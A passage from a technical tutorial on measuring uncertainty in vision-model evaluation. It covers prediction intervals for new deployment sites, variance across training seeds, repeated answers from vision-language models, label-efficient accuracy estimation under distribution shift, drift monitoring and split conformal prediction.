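For the five cities, this is 90 ± 12.4 points, or from about 78% to the ceiling of 100%. Testing more cities makes the average precise, but it does not make the next city resemble the others. With the same mean and standard deviation, the intervals would be:

| Cities tested | Interval for the mean | Prediction interval for a new city |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | ±5.0 points | ±12.4 points |
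| 20 | ±1.9 points | ±8.7 points |
| 100 | ±0.8 points | ±8.1 points |

The formula assumes that accuracy is normally distributed across cities, and five cities are too few to confirm this. The upper limit above 100% also suggests that the assumption is imperfect. Calculating the interval on the log-odds of accuracy a, log[a/(1 − a)], keeps it below 100% and gives 71% to 97%. The seven-point difference at the lower end comes only from the choice of scale.

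A rougher estimate doesn't assume a particular distribution. If six cities are exchangeable, each is equally likely to have the lowest accuracy, so the sixth has a one-in-six chance of falling below the worst of the first five, which had an accuracy of 84% here. To reduce that chance to 5%, the company would have to test 19 cities.

With 1,000 images per city, sampling error contributes about 0.9 to the variance of 16.5 between the observed accuracies, so almost all of the variation is real. With only 50 images per city, sampling error could produce all of that variance. If it did, the prediction interval would be much too wide for the new city's true accuracy.

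Published results often omit the variation between sites. *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) reports the accuracy of standard training on the four styles in PACS, each tested as a style not seen in training: 86.2% on art, 76.0% on cartoons, 95.9% on photographs and 77.1% on sketches. It gives the average as 83.8 ± 0.8. The ±0.8 probably refers to variation between repeated training runs, since the standard deviation between styles is 9.3 points. If we could treat the styles as random draws, the prediction interval for a fifth style would run from 51% to 100%.

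Comparisons between methods have the same problem. DynMoE, another method in that study, is 1.4 points better than standard training on average, but 5.2 points better on cartoons and 5.4 points worse on sketches. Nobody could tell from the average which method would do better on a new style.

### Are future shifts draws from a population?

A prediction interval for a new city assumes that the tested cities and the next one come from the same population. The company can sometimes ensure this by choosing test cities at random. If it plans to enter 300 cities, it can list them and randomly pick five to test, and the interval will then apply fairly well to another random city from the list. If it tests five cities near its headquarters, the interval applies to cities of that kind, and the result for a snowy city in the mountains could fall far outside it.

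Even if the company chooses cities at random, the 95% applies to one new city. If it enters twenty, on average one will fall outside the interval, and a city that falls below it may be the one that matters most for safety.

Changes over time are harder to treat as random draws. Cameras age, car makers alter their designs and cities rebuild their streets, and these changes usually continue in one direction. If accuracy was 95%, 93% and 91% in three successive years, the order of the results matters, so the years are not exchangeable and accuracy in the fourth year is likely to be below the average of the first three. A new kind of vehicle or a change in the labelling rules may have no precedent, in which case past variation is of little use for predicting its effect.

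One alternative is to assume the worst case. *Rural Readiness* (2026) analyses how much data a learner needs when an adversary chooses the new domain, and also considers domains drawn from a distribution over domains. Worst-case guarantees do not require the company to know how often each condition will occur, but they cover only the domains the adversary may choose, so they do not apply to snow unless those domains include it.

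In an ordinary expansion to new cities, the company neither picks cities to make the detector fail nor draws them at random, so neither assumption fits well. The company can choose to test cities with snow, poor lighting or unusual traffic and publish each result. These tests can reveal conditions in which the detector fails, but they do not justify a 95% prediction interval because the cities were chosen deliberately.

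Labelled images from the new city are much more informative than results from other cities. If the detector is about 90% accurate there, roughly 25 independent images drawn at random from the city's traffic would give an interval about as narrow as the prediction interval from the first five cities. With 200 images, the interval would extend about 4 percentage points either way.

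## Variation between training runs and repeated answers

If the company trained the detector again on the same images with the same settings, it would get a slightly different detector, because training usually starts from random weights and goes through the images in random order. A number called the random seed fixes both. Testing one model is enough to find out how good that model is, but to judge the training method, the company has to train and test several models, since another run might have turned out better or worse.

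Differences between training runs can look important. *Torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need* (2021) trained a small network on CIFAR-10 with 500 different seeds and found that the seed alone could produce a gap of half a percentage point in accuracy between two models. Such a gap doesn't show whether the higher-scoring model is actually better or only happened to do well on the test images.

### Lucky runs on CIFAR-10

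Jordan (2023, *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets*) trained a nine-layer network on the same dataset 60,000 times for each of several training lengths, changing only the seed. After 64 epochs (passes through the training images), accuracy averaged 94.42%, with a standard deviation of 0.149 points between runs. The best and worst runs differed by 1.4 points.

Jordan then split the 10,000 test images into two halves. If some seeds produced better networks, the runs that did well on the first half should also do well on the second. The top quarter of runs on the first half must have beaten the average for that half by roughly 0.26 points, but they beat the second-half average by only 0.02.

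The luck doesn't carry over because a network's errors on different images are almost unrelated. In one example, 36.2% of the networks were right about one image and 60.7% about another. If the two results were independent, 21.97% of the networks would get both right, and 21.83% did. This independence is across training runs on fixed images, and whether the images themselves were drawn independently is a separate question. A run's score therefore varies like the number of heads in 10,000 tosses of biased coins.

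This makes it possible to separate luck from quality. Let eᵢ be the share of runs that get image i wrong, and V the variance of the test score between runs. Independent errors alone would produce a variance of (1/n²) Σ eᵢ(1 − eᵢ). Jordan's estimate of the variance in distribution-wise accuracy is the excess over this amount, slightly rescaled:

σ̂² = n/(n − 1) × [V − (1/n²) Σ eᵢ(1 − eᵢ)].

It works because V is the sum of n single-image variances and n(n − 1) covariances between images, all divided by n². Subtracting the single-image variances leaves only the covariances, and multiplying by n/(n − 1) gives their average. If some networks are better overall, they make fewer errors on all kinds of images, so the average covariance is positive. When images are drawn independently, this average equals the variance in distribution-wise accuracy in expectation.

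If errors were independent, the standard deviation across the 64-epoch runs would be 0.145 points, close to the observed 0.149. The estimated standard deviation of distribution-wise accuracy is only 0.033 points. After four epochs, that estimate is 0.52 points and the observed standard deviation is 0.56, so networks trained too briefly do differ in quality.

The estimator needs many runs because it subtracts two nearly equal numbers. With about 800 runs, the random error in V would be as large as the excess that Jordan found on CIFAR-10. The estimator also assumes that test images are independent. If many frames show the same crossing, a network that handles the crossing badly will fail on all of them, and the estimator will partly count these failures as lower overall quality.

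### Predicting the spread from the error rate

For a task with two classes, one can often predict the variance between runs without repeating the training. The prediction relies on a calibration property that trained networks approximately have: of the images that a share q of runs call positive, a share q really are positive. The derivation takes three steps:

1. On a positive image, a share 1 − q of the runs are wrong, and on a negative image, a share q are. The average error rate on these images is q(1 − q) + (1 − q)q = 2q(1 − q).
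2. The variance between runs on any one of them is q(1 − q), which is half the error rate.
3. If errors on different images are independent, averaging over n images divides the variance by n.

The variance of the test score between runs is therefore about

error/(2n).

If a pedestrian/no-pedestrian classifier has a 5% error rate on 1,000 images, that rate should vary by about √(0.05/2,000), or 0.5 percentage points, from run to run. Jordan tested the formula on 511 two-class tasks, made by splitting the ten CIFAR-10 classes into two groups in every possible way, and it explained 99.6% of the variation. With k classes and n images, the same reasoning gives only a minimum variance of error/(kn). The formula also leaves out real differences in quality between runs, so it would be too low wherever those are large.

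### Runs differ more on shifted images

Such differences appear when the test images are unlike the training images. Jordan trained 1,000 ImageNet classifiers that differed only in their seeds and had an average accuracy of 71.0%. He applied his estimator to the ordinary validation images, the rebuilt test set ImageNet-v2, and three sets designed to differ from ImageNet.

| Test images | Standard deviation of distribution-wise accuracy (points) |
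|---|---|
| ImageNet validation set | 0.034 |
| ImageNet-v2 | 0.071 |
| ObjectNet (objects in unusual settings and positions) | 0.179 |
| ImageNet-R (paintings, sculptures, cartoons) | 0.181 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 0.257 |

With a standard deviation of 0.257 points on sketches, a group of 50 models will typically contain two that differ by more than a point. The two smallest standard deviations, 0.034 for the validation set and 0.071 for ImageNet-v2, are uncertain. With 1,000 runs, the validation figure could be anywhere from zero to about 0.05, and ImageNet-v2 has only a fifth as many images, so the difference between them may be due to chance. The figure for sketches is much too large to be explained by chance.

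Every model loses accuracy on ImageNet-v2, but the results vary little between runs, so a shift need not make runs diverge. A seed that does well under one shift does not tend to do well under another. Only ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch, which both contain many sketch-like images, had scores with more than a negligible correlation, and the score on one explained only 14% of the variation in the other.

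D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, had already found larger differences between training runs under stronger shifts. They call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that perform equally well on ordinary test images but behave differently elsewhere. They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard network, and 30 of BiT, a larger one that starts from weights learned on another huge image collection. The table gives average accuracies in percent, with the standard deviation between runs in brackets. The four corruptions are from ImageNet-C at its highest severity.

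| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 75.9 (0.1) | 86.2 (0.1) |
| Pixelation | 19.7 (2.4) | 55.5 (0.8) |
| Contrast | 9.1 (0.8) | 46.2 (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0 (0.7) | 51.5 (0.8) |
| Brightness | 60.7 (0.3) | 72.3 (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9 (0.2) | 52.0 (0.5) |

These are standard deviations of test scores, so they include chance variation from the choice of test images. With 50,000 images, that variation can account for at most 0.22 points under any of the corruptions. The 2.4 points for pixelation therefore reflect almost entirely real differences between the copies, while the figures for brightness may be mostly chance. Accuracy on ordinary images did not reliably predict which copies would be most accurate under a given corruption.

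The medical evidence from the same study is mixed. Ten models for detecting eye disease varied more on photographs from an unfamiliar type of camera than on the standard test images, even after allowing for the smaller number of photographs (p = 0.007). For ten models that classify skin conditions, D'Amour and colleagues checked four skin types and found more variation than expected by chance in only one (p = 0.03). If there were no real effect, four independent tests would produce at least one p-value this low about 11% of the time.

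Runs can also differ in how well they resist attack. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, trained ten small networks to read handwritten digits. The networks' accuracies had a standard deviation of 0.057 points, partly because they stopped each run once it reached 99.4%. They then used a program that tries to prove that no small change to an image alters the network's answer. At one size of change, it succeeded on an average of 54.3% of images, with a standard deviation of 28.9 points between networks. Each network's figure came from only 100 images, but that can explain a standard deviation of at most five points, and networks that did well on one half of the images also did well on the other. For a second task, finding frost in pictures of Mars, most of the standard deviations were between 4.9 and 6.3 points, so the chance selection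 of images could account for much of the variation.

### Why shift separates the runs

Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Mądry (2024), in *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You*, offer an explanation based on logistic regression, a simple model that classifies by a weighted sum of features. Suppose that the training images never vary in some respect, such as lighting. Training then has no reason to change the weights for that respect. They prove that the final weights are

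w = w* + (the part of the initial weights that the training data do not touch),

where w* depends only on the training data. Two runs with different initial weights will agree on any image that varies only in ways the training images did, but they can disagree on an image that contains something new. By this account, a detector trained only by day will behave at night partly as its random initial weights dictate.

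Jordan's results fit this well, since the variance was 13 times as high on sketches as on ImageNet-v2, whose images resemble the training images. He presents them in an appendix as evidence that the theory holds for neural networks, although he describes the cause as unknown in the main text.

The more cautious description seems right, because initial weights can't explain all the variation between runs. In logistic regression, the order of the training images doesn't affect the final weights. *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations* (2023) trained copies of CLIP from identical initial weights to judge whether two objects are the same, varying only the order of the images. In two of the setups, one or two of the five copies did much worse than the rest on all three sets of unfamiliar images. Jordan also found, on ordinary CIFAR-10 images, that multiplying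 a single initial weight by 1.001 eventually changed almost as many predictions as a new seed. The theory is therefore better at predicting which images the runs will differ on than at explaining why they differ.

Later work found the same pattern but did not establish its cause. In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026), six training runs of a speech model had error rates within 0.04 points of one another on familiar recordings but up to 8.57 points apart on a different collection.

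### How many runs a comparison needs

Suppose the company wants to know whether a new training method beats its current one. Let s be the standard deviation of the difference between one run of each method, and Δ the smallest difference worth detecting. For an 80% chance of finding such a difference at the 5% level, the standard calculation gives

R ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² s²/Δ² = 7.8 s²/Δ²

runs of each method. If both methods vary as much as Jordan's CIFAR-10 networks, s is 0.21 points, and detecting a difference of 0.1 points takes about 35 runs of each. For a one-point difference on pixelated images with D'Amour and colleagues' ResNet-50, it would take about 90. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) suggests estimating s from a pilot of about ten seeds. That estimate is itself uncertain by about a quarter, which makes the required number of runs uncertain by almost half.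 Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018), in *How Many Random Seeds?*, who worked out such calculations for reinforcement learning, also warn that the error rates can be wrong when the data violate the assumptions of the test.

Three runs, a common choice, are rarely enough to detect small differences. *Adaptive Observation Control for Active Visual Recognition* (2026) compared two versions of a model on ImageNet-R with three seeds each and found a difference of 0.1 points, with a 95% interval from −0.62 to 0.82. By the formula above, confirming a difference that small would take nearly 70 seeds.

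It also helps to report how often one method beats the other, as *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) recommends. In the CIFAR-10 example, a method that is 0.1 points better on average would win only about 68% of single-run comparisons.

### Seed spread and sampling error

Repeating the training does nothing about the choice of test images. If the company trains R models and tests them all on the same n images, the variance of their average score is approximately

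B/n + W/(nR) + D²/R,

where B and W are the variances between and within images, as with repeated noise draws, and D is the standard deviation of distribution-wise accuracy. More runs shrink only the last two terms. In Jordan's CIFAR-10 experiment, the standard error is 0.23 points for a single run and 0.18 for the average of all 60,000. Someone who divided the spread between runs by √60,000 would report 0.0006.

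The opposite mistake is to treat the sampling interval of one run as the uncertainty about a method. *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* (2026) adapted an object detector with a few labelled examples and repeated the training with three seeds. On images of lacrosse games, the average precision was 24.1, 11.0 and 13.2. An interval computed from the test images for the first run would not account for this variation between seeds. Either test-set sampling or variation between training runs can be the larger source of error. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), a study of language models, found that the variation between training runs was about twice the usual error bar.

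### Repeated answers from one model

A vision-language model, which answers questions about images in words, can give different answers to the same question without retraining. It writes its answer piece by piece, and a setting called temperature controls how randomly it picks each piece. In *Assessing Visual Privacy Risks in Multimodal AI* (2025), models gave identical answers in three runs at a temperature of 0.1 but different ones at 1.0. Temperature can also change the average score. DeepSeek-VL's score on a recognition task fell from 20% to 12% when the temperature rose from 0.1 to 1.0.

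Even at a temperature of zero, where the model always picks the most probable piece, its answers can vary. Computers round the result of every addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total, which can change the model's pick when two pieces are almost equally probable. *I Don't Miss You, but I Do* (2026) explains that the order can depend on which requests the software processes together. When its researchers ran the same test three times, one or two answers changed each time. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) found that the type and number of graphics processors also affect the accuracy of text models, and that more precise arithmetic nearly eliminates the problem.

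The size of the effect varies widely. In *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, three open models gave the same answers every time, while GPT-4o averaged 74.69% over 31 runs on 625 images, with a 95% interval of ±0.19 points. Models that reason before answering can vary more, because the reasoning is also random. *A Deterministic Evidence Layer for Vision-Language Autism Screening from Naturalistic Home Video* (2026) tested Gemini 2.5 Pro five times with the same request about 43 video clips. Accuracy averaged 73.0%, with a standard deviation of 3.5 points and a 7-point gap between the best and worst runs. With the newer Gemini 3.1 Pro, between 16% and 37% of the clips received different labels in different runs, depending on the setup.

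Even there, the choice of clips adds more variation than repeated runs do. With 43 independent clips, the standard error of one run is about 6.8 points, and averaging any number of repeats would lower it only to about 5.8. The difference between the two sources of variation is much greater in *VANTAGE-Bench* (2026), a test of how models understand video from fixed cameras. The table compares the variation across three runs of Qwen3-VL-8B at a temperature of zero with the model's bootstrap intervals, in points on a 100-point scale.

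| Task | Standard deviation over three runs | 95% interval for the choice of test items |
|---|---|---|
| Verifying events | 0.31 | ±7.64 |
| Answering questions | 0.09 | ±2.68 |
| Pointing at objects | 0.42 | ±2.94 |
| Captioning | 0.32 | ±2.26 |
| Tracking objects | 0.40 | ±2.90 |

A reader who mistook 0.31 for the uncertainty of the event score would accept differences between models that 163 test items are too few to establish.

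Repeats are still useful for measuring how reliable individual answers are. A model with an 80% chance of answering each question correctly gets three out of three attempts right on only 51% of questions. A model with the same accuracy that always repeats its answers gets all three right on 80%. The autism study reports both the average accuracy and the share of clips labelled correctly in every run.

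### Wording and image size

Rewording a request can change a model's accuracy more than repeating the same request does. In *Promptception*, Ismithdeen, Khattak and Khan (2025) tried 61 wordings on ten models and found accuracy differences of up to 15%. When they repeated the same wording with open models, the standard deviation was below 0.3 points. One small model, InternVL2.5-1B, scored 50.0% on a set of image questions with the simplest wording but averaged 43.6% across the wordings, excluding the extremes. Some of the 61 wordings were deliberately bad, such as an instruction to answer like a careless student, so the full range probably overstates the effect of ordinary rephrasing.

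Images also have to be resized to fit the model. *Reading Right, Answering Wrong* (2026) cites earlier work in which adding a blank border, which contains no information, changed a model's accuracy. *Can't Find Waldo* (2026) tested ten models by enlarging images and adding borders, and found that an image's original size affected initially wrong answers more than initially right ones.

Wording and resizing are usually fixed choices, so repeating the test with the same ones would reproduce any gain or loss they cause. If the company always uses one wording and one image size, it should test the model with those. If drivers can phrase their own questions, the wordings are a sample, as the cities are, and the company needs to test many of both.

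## Estimating accuracy in deployment from few labels or none

When a company enters a new city, its cameras collect thousands of images a day, but people have to label them. The company may therefore try to estimate its detector's accuracy there from labelled images of the old city and unlabelled images of the new one. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) prove in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* that this is impossible without an assumption, because the same unlabelled images are compatible with different correct labels.

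Suppose a simple classifier reports whether an image shows a pedestrian. In the old city, half of the images show one. The classifier finds 80% of the pedestrians and raises a false alarm on 10% of the other images, so it is right 85% of the time and reports a pedestrian in 45% of images. In the new city, it reports a pedestrian in only 24% of images. At least three explanations fit:

- The new city has fewer pedestrians, but they look the same (label shift). Then 20% of images show a pedestrian, and the accuracy is 0.2 × 80% + 0.8 × 90% = 88%.
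- The mix of images has changed, but similar images still have the same right answers (covariate shift). In the old city, the classifier was right in 88.9% of cases when it reported a pedestrian and 81.8% when it did not. If those rates still hold, the accuracy is 0.24 × 88.9% + 0.76 × 81.8% = 83.5%.
- The streets are empty, and the classifier is reacting to people on advertising posters. The accuracy is then 76%.

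Collecting more unlabelled images would make the 24% more precise but would not show which explanation is right. Garg and colleagues show that one can work out the accuracy of an arbitrary classifier only if the assumptions fix the probability of each label for every deployment image. Anyone who knew those probabilities could also build the best possible classifier, so in this sense estimating accuracy is as hard as solving the task. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) proposes a newer method for unlabelled images and states covariate shift as its assumption.

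### Reweighting the old test images

Under covariate shift, the old test images may still be useful, but they are in the wrong proportions. Reweighting corrects this by giving each image a weight that reflects how much more common such images are in deployment than in the test:

Â = Σ wᵢcᵢ / Σ wᵢ, with wᵢ = q(xᵢ)/p(xᵢ).

Under label shift, the weight is instead the ratio of the class frequencies, q(y)/p(y).

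If 100 of 1,000 test images were taken at night, but half of the driving in the deployment city happens at night, each night image gets a weight of 0.5/0.1 = 5 and each day image a weight of 0.5/0.9 ≈ 0.56. A detector that is right on 96% of day images and 80% of night images then has an unweighted accuracy of 94.4% and a reweighted accuracy of 88.0%.

The correction makes the estimate less precise, because 100 night images now determine half of it. The usual formula for the effective sample size is

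n_eff = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ²,

which gives 1,000²/2,778 = 360. The formula assumes that results vary equally at every weight. In this example they vary more at night, where the detector makes more errors, so even 360 is too optimistic. The standard error is 2.0 percentage points, as it would be with about 257 random images from the new city.

Reweighting cannot help with kinds of images that the test set lacks. If the old test set has no snow, p(x) is zero for snowy images, and the reweighted score describes only driving without snow. If 5% of the driving is in snow and the detector is 88% accurate otherwise, its overall accuracy could be anywhere from 83.6% to 88.6%, depending on its accuracy in snow. With 30% snow, the range would be 61.6% to 91.6%.

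Day and night images are easy to count, but nobody knows q(x)/p(x) for all the differences between two cities. A common solution is to train a second model to tell old images from new ones, using equal numbers of each. If it gives an image a probability d of being new, the image's weight is d/(1 − d). If the model can tell almost all the images apart, the old test set contains hardly any images like those from the new city, and the weights are of little use.

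### Choosing which images to label

If the company labels images selected at random from the new city's traffic, it can estimate accuracy there without an assumption about the shift. It can get a more precise estimate from the same number of labels by stratified sampling, in which it divides the unlabelled images into groups and labels a random sample from each. The estimate is then the average of the groups' accuracies, weighted by each group's known share Wₕ of all images.

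Let Sₕ be the standard deviation of the results within group h. If the company distributes n labels in proportion to the size of the groups, the variance of the estimate is

Σ WₕSₕ² / n.

The best distribution, called Neyman allocation, gives each group labels in proportion to WₕSₕ, so that large and unpredictable groups get more. The variance is then

(Σ WₕSₕ)² / n.

How much this helps depends on the groups. The table gives the standard error, in percentage points, for 1,000 labels and an overall accuracy of 88%. In one case, the company groups images by day and night, as above. In the other, it groups them by the detector's confidence, and the detector is right on 99% of the 80% of images where it is most confident and on 44% of the rest.

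| | Day and night | High and low confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Simple random sample | 1.03 | 1.03 |
| Labels in proportion to group size | 1.00 | 0.76 |
| Neyman allocation | 0.94 | 0.57 |

Day and night are poor groups for this purpose because the detector makes errors in both. Grouping by confidence separates the errors much better, and Neyman allocation then needs less than a third of the labels to match the precision of a simple random sample.

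In *A Framework for Efficient Model Evaluation through Stratification, Sampling, and Estimation*, Fogliato, Patil and colleagues (2024) recommend grouping images by the predicted probability that the model is right. This probability can be the model's own confidence or come from a stronger model. They prove that if the prediction is accurate, the best groups for proportional sampling are those found by k-means, a standard algorithm that makes the values within each group as similar as possible.

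They tested this with ten groups on many image-classification tasks, using CLIP. Stratified sampling needed about a tenth as many labels as simple random sampling on CIFAR-10 and a fifth as many on photographs of car models, but it saved nothing on Dmlab Frames, a set of computer-rendered scenes. CLIP's confidence on those scenes was about the same for right and wrong answers, so it could not separate the images into useful groups.

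Neyman allocation is riskier than proportional sampling because it requires estimating how much the results vary in each group. On one set of photographs, it assigned too few labels to the images CLIP classified with high confidence, even though CLIP still made a fair number of errors on them. When confidence was poorly calibrated, Neyman allocation was sometimes worse than simple random sampling. Fogliato and colleagues fixed this by calibrating the confidence on a random half of each dataset, but that takes far more labels than a company with a budget of 100 labels would have. They mainly recommend proportional sampling, which does not need this calibration.

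They also warn that the savings may shrink on shifted images, where confidence predicts errors less reliably. The estimate would still be right on average, because confidence is used only to choose which images to label.

### Correcting a prediction with a few labels

If the company has already labelled a simple random sample, it can still use the unlabelled images. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) introduced a general method that starts from a model's predictions on many unlabelled cases and corrects their average error using a few labelled ones. To estimate accuracy, let gᵢ be the predicted probability that the detector is right on image i. The estimate is

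Â = λ × (mean of g on the unlabelled images) + (mean of c − λg on the labelled images).

Suppose λ = 1 and there are 10,000 unlabelled and 200 labelled images. The predicted accuracy is 93% on the unlabelled images and 92% on the labelled ones, but the accuracy measured from the labels is 87%. The prediction is five percentage points too high on the labelled images, so the corrected estimate is 93 − 5 = 88%. The labels alone would give 87%, because these 200 images happened to be slightly harder than average.

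*Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) notes that the estimate is unbiased for any fixed λ, even if the predictions are biased. This assumes only that the labelled and unlabelled images are random draws from the same population. A company that labels only city-centre images therefore cannot use them to correct predictions for the suburbs.

The reduction in labels needed depends on the correlation ρ between predicted and actual correctness. With plenty of unlabelled images and the best λ, the variance is 1 − ρ² times that of an estimate from labels alone. A correlation of 0.5 therefore reduces the number of labels needed by a quarter, 0.7 by about half, and 0.95 by about nine-tenths. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) derives formulas for planning such studies and confirms that uninformative predictions do not reduce the number needed.

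Fogliato and colleagues tested a version with λ = 1. With calibrated confidence, it was never worse than labels alone and saved about as much as proportional stratified sampling. Combining the two brought almost no further gain, since both use the same information. With uncalibrated confidence, the λ = 1 version was sometimes much worse than labels alone. Choosing λ from the data is meant to prevent this, because λ can then be set to 0, which ignores the predictions. But Eyre and Madras found in *Regression for the Mean* (2024) that even this version can do worse than labels alone when labels are scarce. They compare the problem to fitting a regression line to very few points and propose more stable ways to fit it.

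When *Prediction-Powered Inference* skipped the correction and treated the predictions as labels on several real tasks, the resulting confidence interval missed the true value every time.

### Estimates from confidence and disagreement

When there are no labels from deployment, the simplest estimate of accuracy is the detector's average confidence on the new images. This assumes that its confidence still matches its accuracy on those images, which is often false after a shift.

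Garg and colleagues propose a method called average thresholded confidence, which needs only a cut-off:

1. Measure the accuracy on labelled images from the old city, say 95%.
2. Find the confidence that 95% of those images exceed, say 0.62.
3. Count the share of new images with a confidence above 0.62. If it is 88%, the estimated accuracy is 88%.

The confidence values don't have to be right, but the method assumes the same cut-off would match the accuracy in the new city.

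The share of images on which two training runs of the same model disagree can also be used to estimate the model's error rate. Suppose there are two classes and a share q of runs would call an image positive. Two runs then disagree on it with probability 2q(1 − q). The previous section showed that this is also the average error rate on such images if a share q of them really are positive.

The table gives the average error that Garg and colleagues measured for these estimates, in percentage points. Their reweighting method weights each old image based on how common its confidence level is among the new images. The Living-17 dataset combines related ImageNet classes into 17 broader ones. In its harder version, the test images show subgroups absent from training, much like testing a detector on children after training it on adults.

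| Shift | Average confidence | Disagreement | Reweighting | Confidence cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, newly collected photographs | 6.0 | 6.2 | 6.5 | 2.2 |
| ImageNet, corrupted images | 8.5 | 6.3 | 10.1 | 2.5 |
| Satellite images | 12.8 | 5.7 | 4.3 | 2.7 |
| Living-17, familiar subgroups | 10.5 | 9.9 | 11.1 | 4.0 |
| Living-17, new subgroups | 26.1 | 23.5 | 27.0 | 14.5 |

The cut-off method is clearly the best of the four, and an error of two or three points is good enough for many purposes. But the method is off by 14.5 points on new subgroups and by 20.1 points on a similar dataset of objects. Labelling ten randomly chosen images would give an average error below 14.5 points, whatever the model's accuracy. A version of the method that uses the spread of the model's probabilities instead of its highest confidence is still off by 11.4 points on the new subgroups.

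Garg and colleagues also analyse a simple model with one reliable cue and one misleading cue. They prove that the cut-off method estimates accuracy correctly if the shift changes only how often the misleading cue matches the label. If the clearest examples of the reliable cue become rarer, the method overestimates accuracy. The company cannot tell from unlabelled images which of these changes it faces.

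### Estimates from agreement between many models

The accuracies of different models before and after a shift often lie close to a straight line, but fitting that line requires labels from deployment. Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, found a way around this for neural networks. They measured how often pairs of models give the same answer, which requires no labels, and found that agreement before and after a shift often follows nearly the same line as accuracy. Their simpler method has three steps:

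1. Measure the agreement between every pair of models on the old images and on the new ones.
2. Apply Φ⁻¹ to these values and fit a line with slope a and intercept b.
3. Estimate each model's new accuracy as Φ(a Φ⁻¹(old accuracy) + b).

If a is 0.9 and b is −0.3, a detector that was 95% accurate in the old city should be about 88% accurate in the new one.

The main method in the study also uses each model's agreement with the others in deployment. Its average error was 1.3 points on satellite images, 1.5 on CIFAR-10 images with simulated fog, and 2.1 on ImageNet-v2. Baek and colleagues state that the error is at most 2% where agreement follows a line, but their results include a 3.9-point error on CIFAR-10.2, another rebuilt version of CIFAR-10.

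With this method, the company can check whether agreement follows a line before using the estimate. On tissue images from a new hospital, the line explained only 23% of the variation in agreement, which was a clear warning, and the estimate was off by 5.5 points. But without labels, the company can't check whether accuracy follows the same line. On CIFAR-10.2, the line explained 99.6% of the variation in agreement, but its slope was 0.84 and the slope for accuracy was 0.77. The estimate was off by nearly four points, and a company without labels would have had no reason to expect that.

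The method assumes that the models' shared mistakes do not change much. If every model learned from the same images to overlook people on scooters, they would all agree on the wrong answer in a city full of scooters. Versions saved during a single training run also worked, with errors of 2.2 points on one rebuilt CIFAR-10 set and 3.6 on ImageNet-v2, so the company doesn't need a large collection of models.

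### Drift tests and runtime monitoring

Conditions can also change after a detector goes into use. A drift test compares recent images with the original test images and raises an alarm if they differ by more than chance would explain. One option is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on the detector's confidence. For every confidence level, it compares the share of old and new images below that level, and it takes the largest gap. With n old and m new independent images, a gap above about

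1.36 √(1/n + 1/m)

would occur by chance in 5% of tests. This is 6.1 percentage points for 1,000 images of each kind and 0.6 for 100,000.

A drift test detects changes in the images, which don't always reduce accuracy. With 100,000 images it will detect differences too small to matter, and it cannot detect a change in the labelling rules that leaves the images unchanged. Daily tests at the 5% level would also raise about 18 false alarms a year, and many more if the recent images are frames from a few drives, because the test assumes the images are independent.

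Torpmann-Hagen, Halvorsen and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Runtime Verification, Evaluation and Risk Assessment of Visual Deep Learning Systems*, turn such alarms into a running estimate of accuracy. They use a shift detector, a program that marks each image or batch as familiar or shifted. Since it makes mistakes, the share of alarms t is not the share of shifted images s. If the program catches a share u of shifted images and correctly passes a share v of familiar ones, then

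s = (t − (1 − v)) / (u + v − 1).

Suppose a program that detects shifted images raises an alarm on 90% of shifted images and 10% of familiar ones. If it raises an alarm on 34% of all images in deployment, the share of shifted images is (0.34 − 0.10)/0.80 = 30%. A pedestrian detector that is 95% accurate on familiar images and 80% accurate on shifted ones would then have a current accuracy of 0.7 × 95% + 0.3 × 80% = 90.5%.

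In simulated deployments on five image datasets, this estimate was typically off by 1 to 10 percentage points. The ordinary test score did about as well when shifts were rare but far worse when they were common. On wildlife camera photographs, for example, accuracy was 91% for familiar cameras and 31% for new ones.

The method assumes that u, v and the accuracy on shifted images stay the same, but shifts can differ greatly. A model that outlines polyps found 87% of them on familiar images, where an outline counted as correct if the overlap was more than one half. On three collections from elsewhere, it found 74%, 71% and 33%. If the company measured 71% in advance and then met images like those in the hardest collection 30% of the time, the estimate would be 11 points too high.

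A weak shift detector makes the estimate unstable. On one dataset, u and v averaged only 61% for the best available program. The denominator is then 0.22, which multiplies any error in the share of alarms by 4.5. Averaging over a longer period reduces the random part of this error but delays the response to new conditions.

Monitoring confidence alone can make a failure look like an improvement. *Assessing Calibration and Conformal Coverage of SAR Perception Models under Sim-to-Real Shift* (Argüello Ron, Cruz Ulloa et al., 2026) tested two models for search-and-rescue robots on simulated images of a disaster site and on photographs of a physical copy. For one model, the average gap between confidence and accuracy fell from 45 percentage points on the simulated images to 3.5 on the photographs, and accuracy rose from 54.0% to 98.5%. But these figures covered only the pixels that the model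 labelled, which fell from 6% of all pixels in the simulated images to 1% in the photographs.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction does not estimate accuracy. It makes a classifier return a set of classes that contains the right one with a chosen probability, such as 90%. The basic version, split conformal prediction, has three steps:

1. Run the classifier on n labelled calibration images that were not part of its training. For each, compute a score that is high when the classifier gives the right class a low probability, such as 1 minus that probability.
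2. Sort the scores and take the one at position (n + 1) × 0.9, rounded up. With 999 images, this is the 900th.
3. For a new image, return every class whose score is no higher than this threshold. If the threshold is 0.7, the set contains every class with a probability of at least 0.3.

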